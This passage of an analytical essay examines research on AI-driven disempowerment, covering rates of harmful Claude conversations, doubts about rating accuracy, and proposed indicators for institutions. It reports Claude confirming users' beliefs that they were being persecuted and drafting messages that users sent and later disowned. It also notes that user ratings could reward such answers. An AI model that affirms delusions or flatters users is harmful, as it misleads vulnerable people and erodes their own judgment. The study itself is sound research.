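| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severely vulnerable users | About 0.3% |

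In the sample, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases each day. In some conversations in the sample, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies or relatives were persecuting them. In others, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and sent them. Some of these users later wrote that "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

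The ratings are less reliable than a figure as precise as 0.076% suggests. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that a few errors could distort their estimated rate. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise estimates. The ratings could also miss harm, since a user who regrets a decision may never return to say so.

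The study classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Changes in topic do not fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. But different people may have given feedback over time, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and the study cannot separate these causes.

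Users gave conversations with disempowering potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its AI on such ratings could unintentionally encourage the behaviour, as the simulated audiences of El and Zou encouraged false claims. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 invented prompts with a preference model, which scores answers during training. Picking its highest-scoring answer from up to 32 per prompt hardly changed the rate of disempowering answers.

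None of these figures measures people's influence over institutions. A woman who understands her situation perfectly and acts on her own values counts as situationally empowered, even if her government no longer needs her work or listens to her vote. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest that situational disempowerment could still contribute, because teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If those teams' work reflects their members' values less faithfully, more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people want.

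The sample also leaves out much of what matters for institutions. A tax office using AI to assess returns probably wouldn't use a consumer chat service. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had some of the lowest rates, yet AI could soon make many people in that field less necessary. If a programmer used Claude to automate her own department, the study would count the conversation as harmless.

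### Indicators for institutions

To measure gradual disempowerment directly, researchers would have to observe the institutions. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, including AI's share of economic output, tracked separately from the shares of labour and capital. The tax model is a reason to track how much of a government's revenue depends on wages as well. Both figures could change for unrelated reasons, such as an ageing population or a rise in the price of oil, and neither would show whether voters still had influence. To assess voters' influence, researchers could examine whether policy still changes after elections, especially where the public and the most automated industries want different things.

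Risk analysis should measure people's skills separately. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarizes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which governments delegate to AI because people are slow, people lose their skills through lack of practice, and resistance then becomes less and less possible. An agency could test for lost skills by running part of its work without AI for a week and recording which decisions its staff could still make and explain. A hospital or benefits office could do this cheaply now, while it still has enough experienced staff to show what a good result looks like.

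*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also questions whether institutions serve people as well today as the argument assumes. If they don't, some of the failures that appear to result from AI may have existed before it. DuPont's neighbours had little influence over the company in 1984, so a fall in their influence after automation might be hard to detect. Researchers therefore need measurements from before an institution adopts AI, and ideally from similar institutions that adopt it later.

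An auditor could test how much influence an official has by inserting a few clearly wrong recommendations among the AI's and checking whether the official rejects them, and whether the rejection changes what the institution does. The auditor could learn more this way than by counting the decisions the official signs, which would be easy but could mislead because the official may approve everything the AI recommends.
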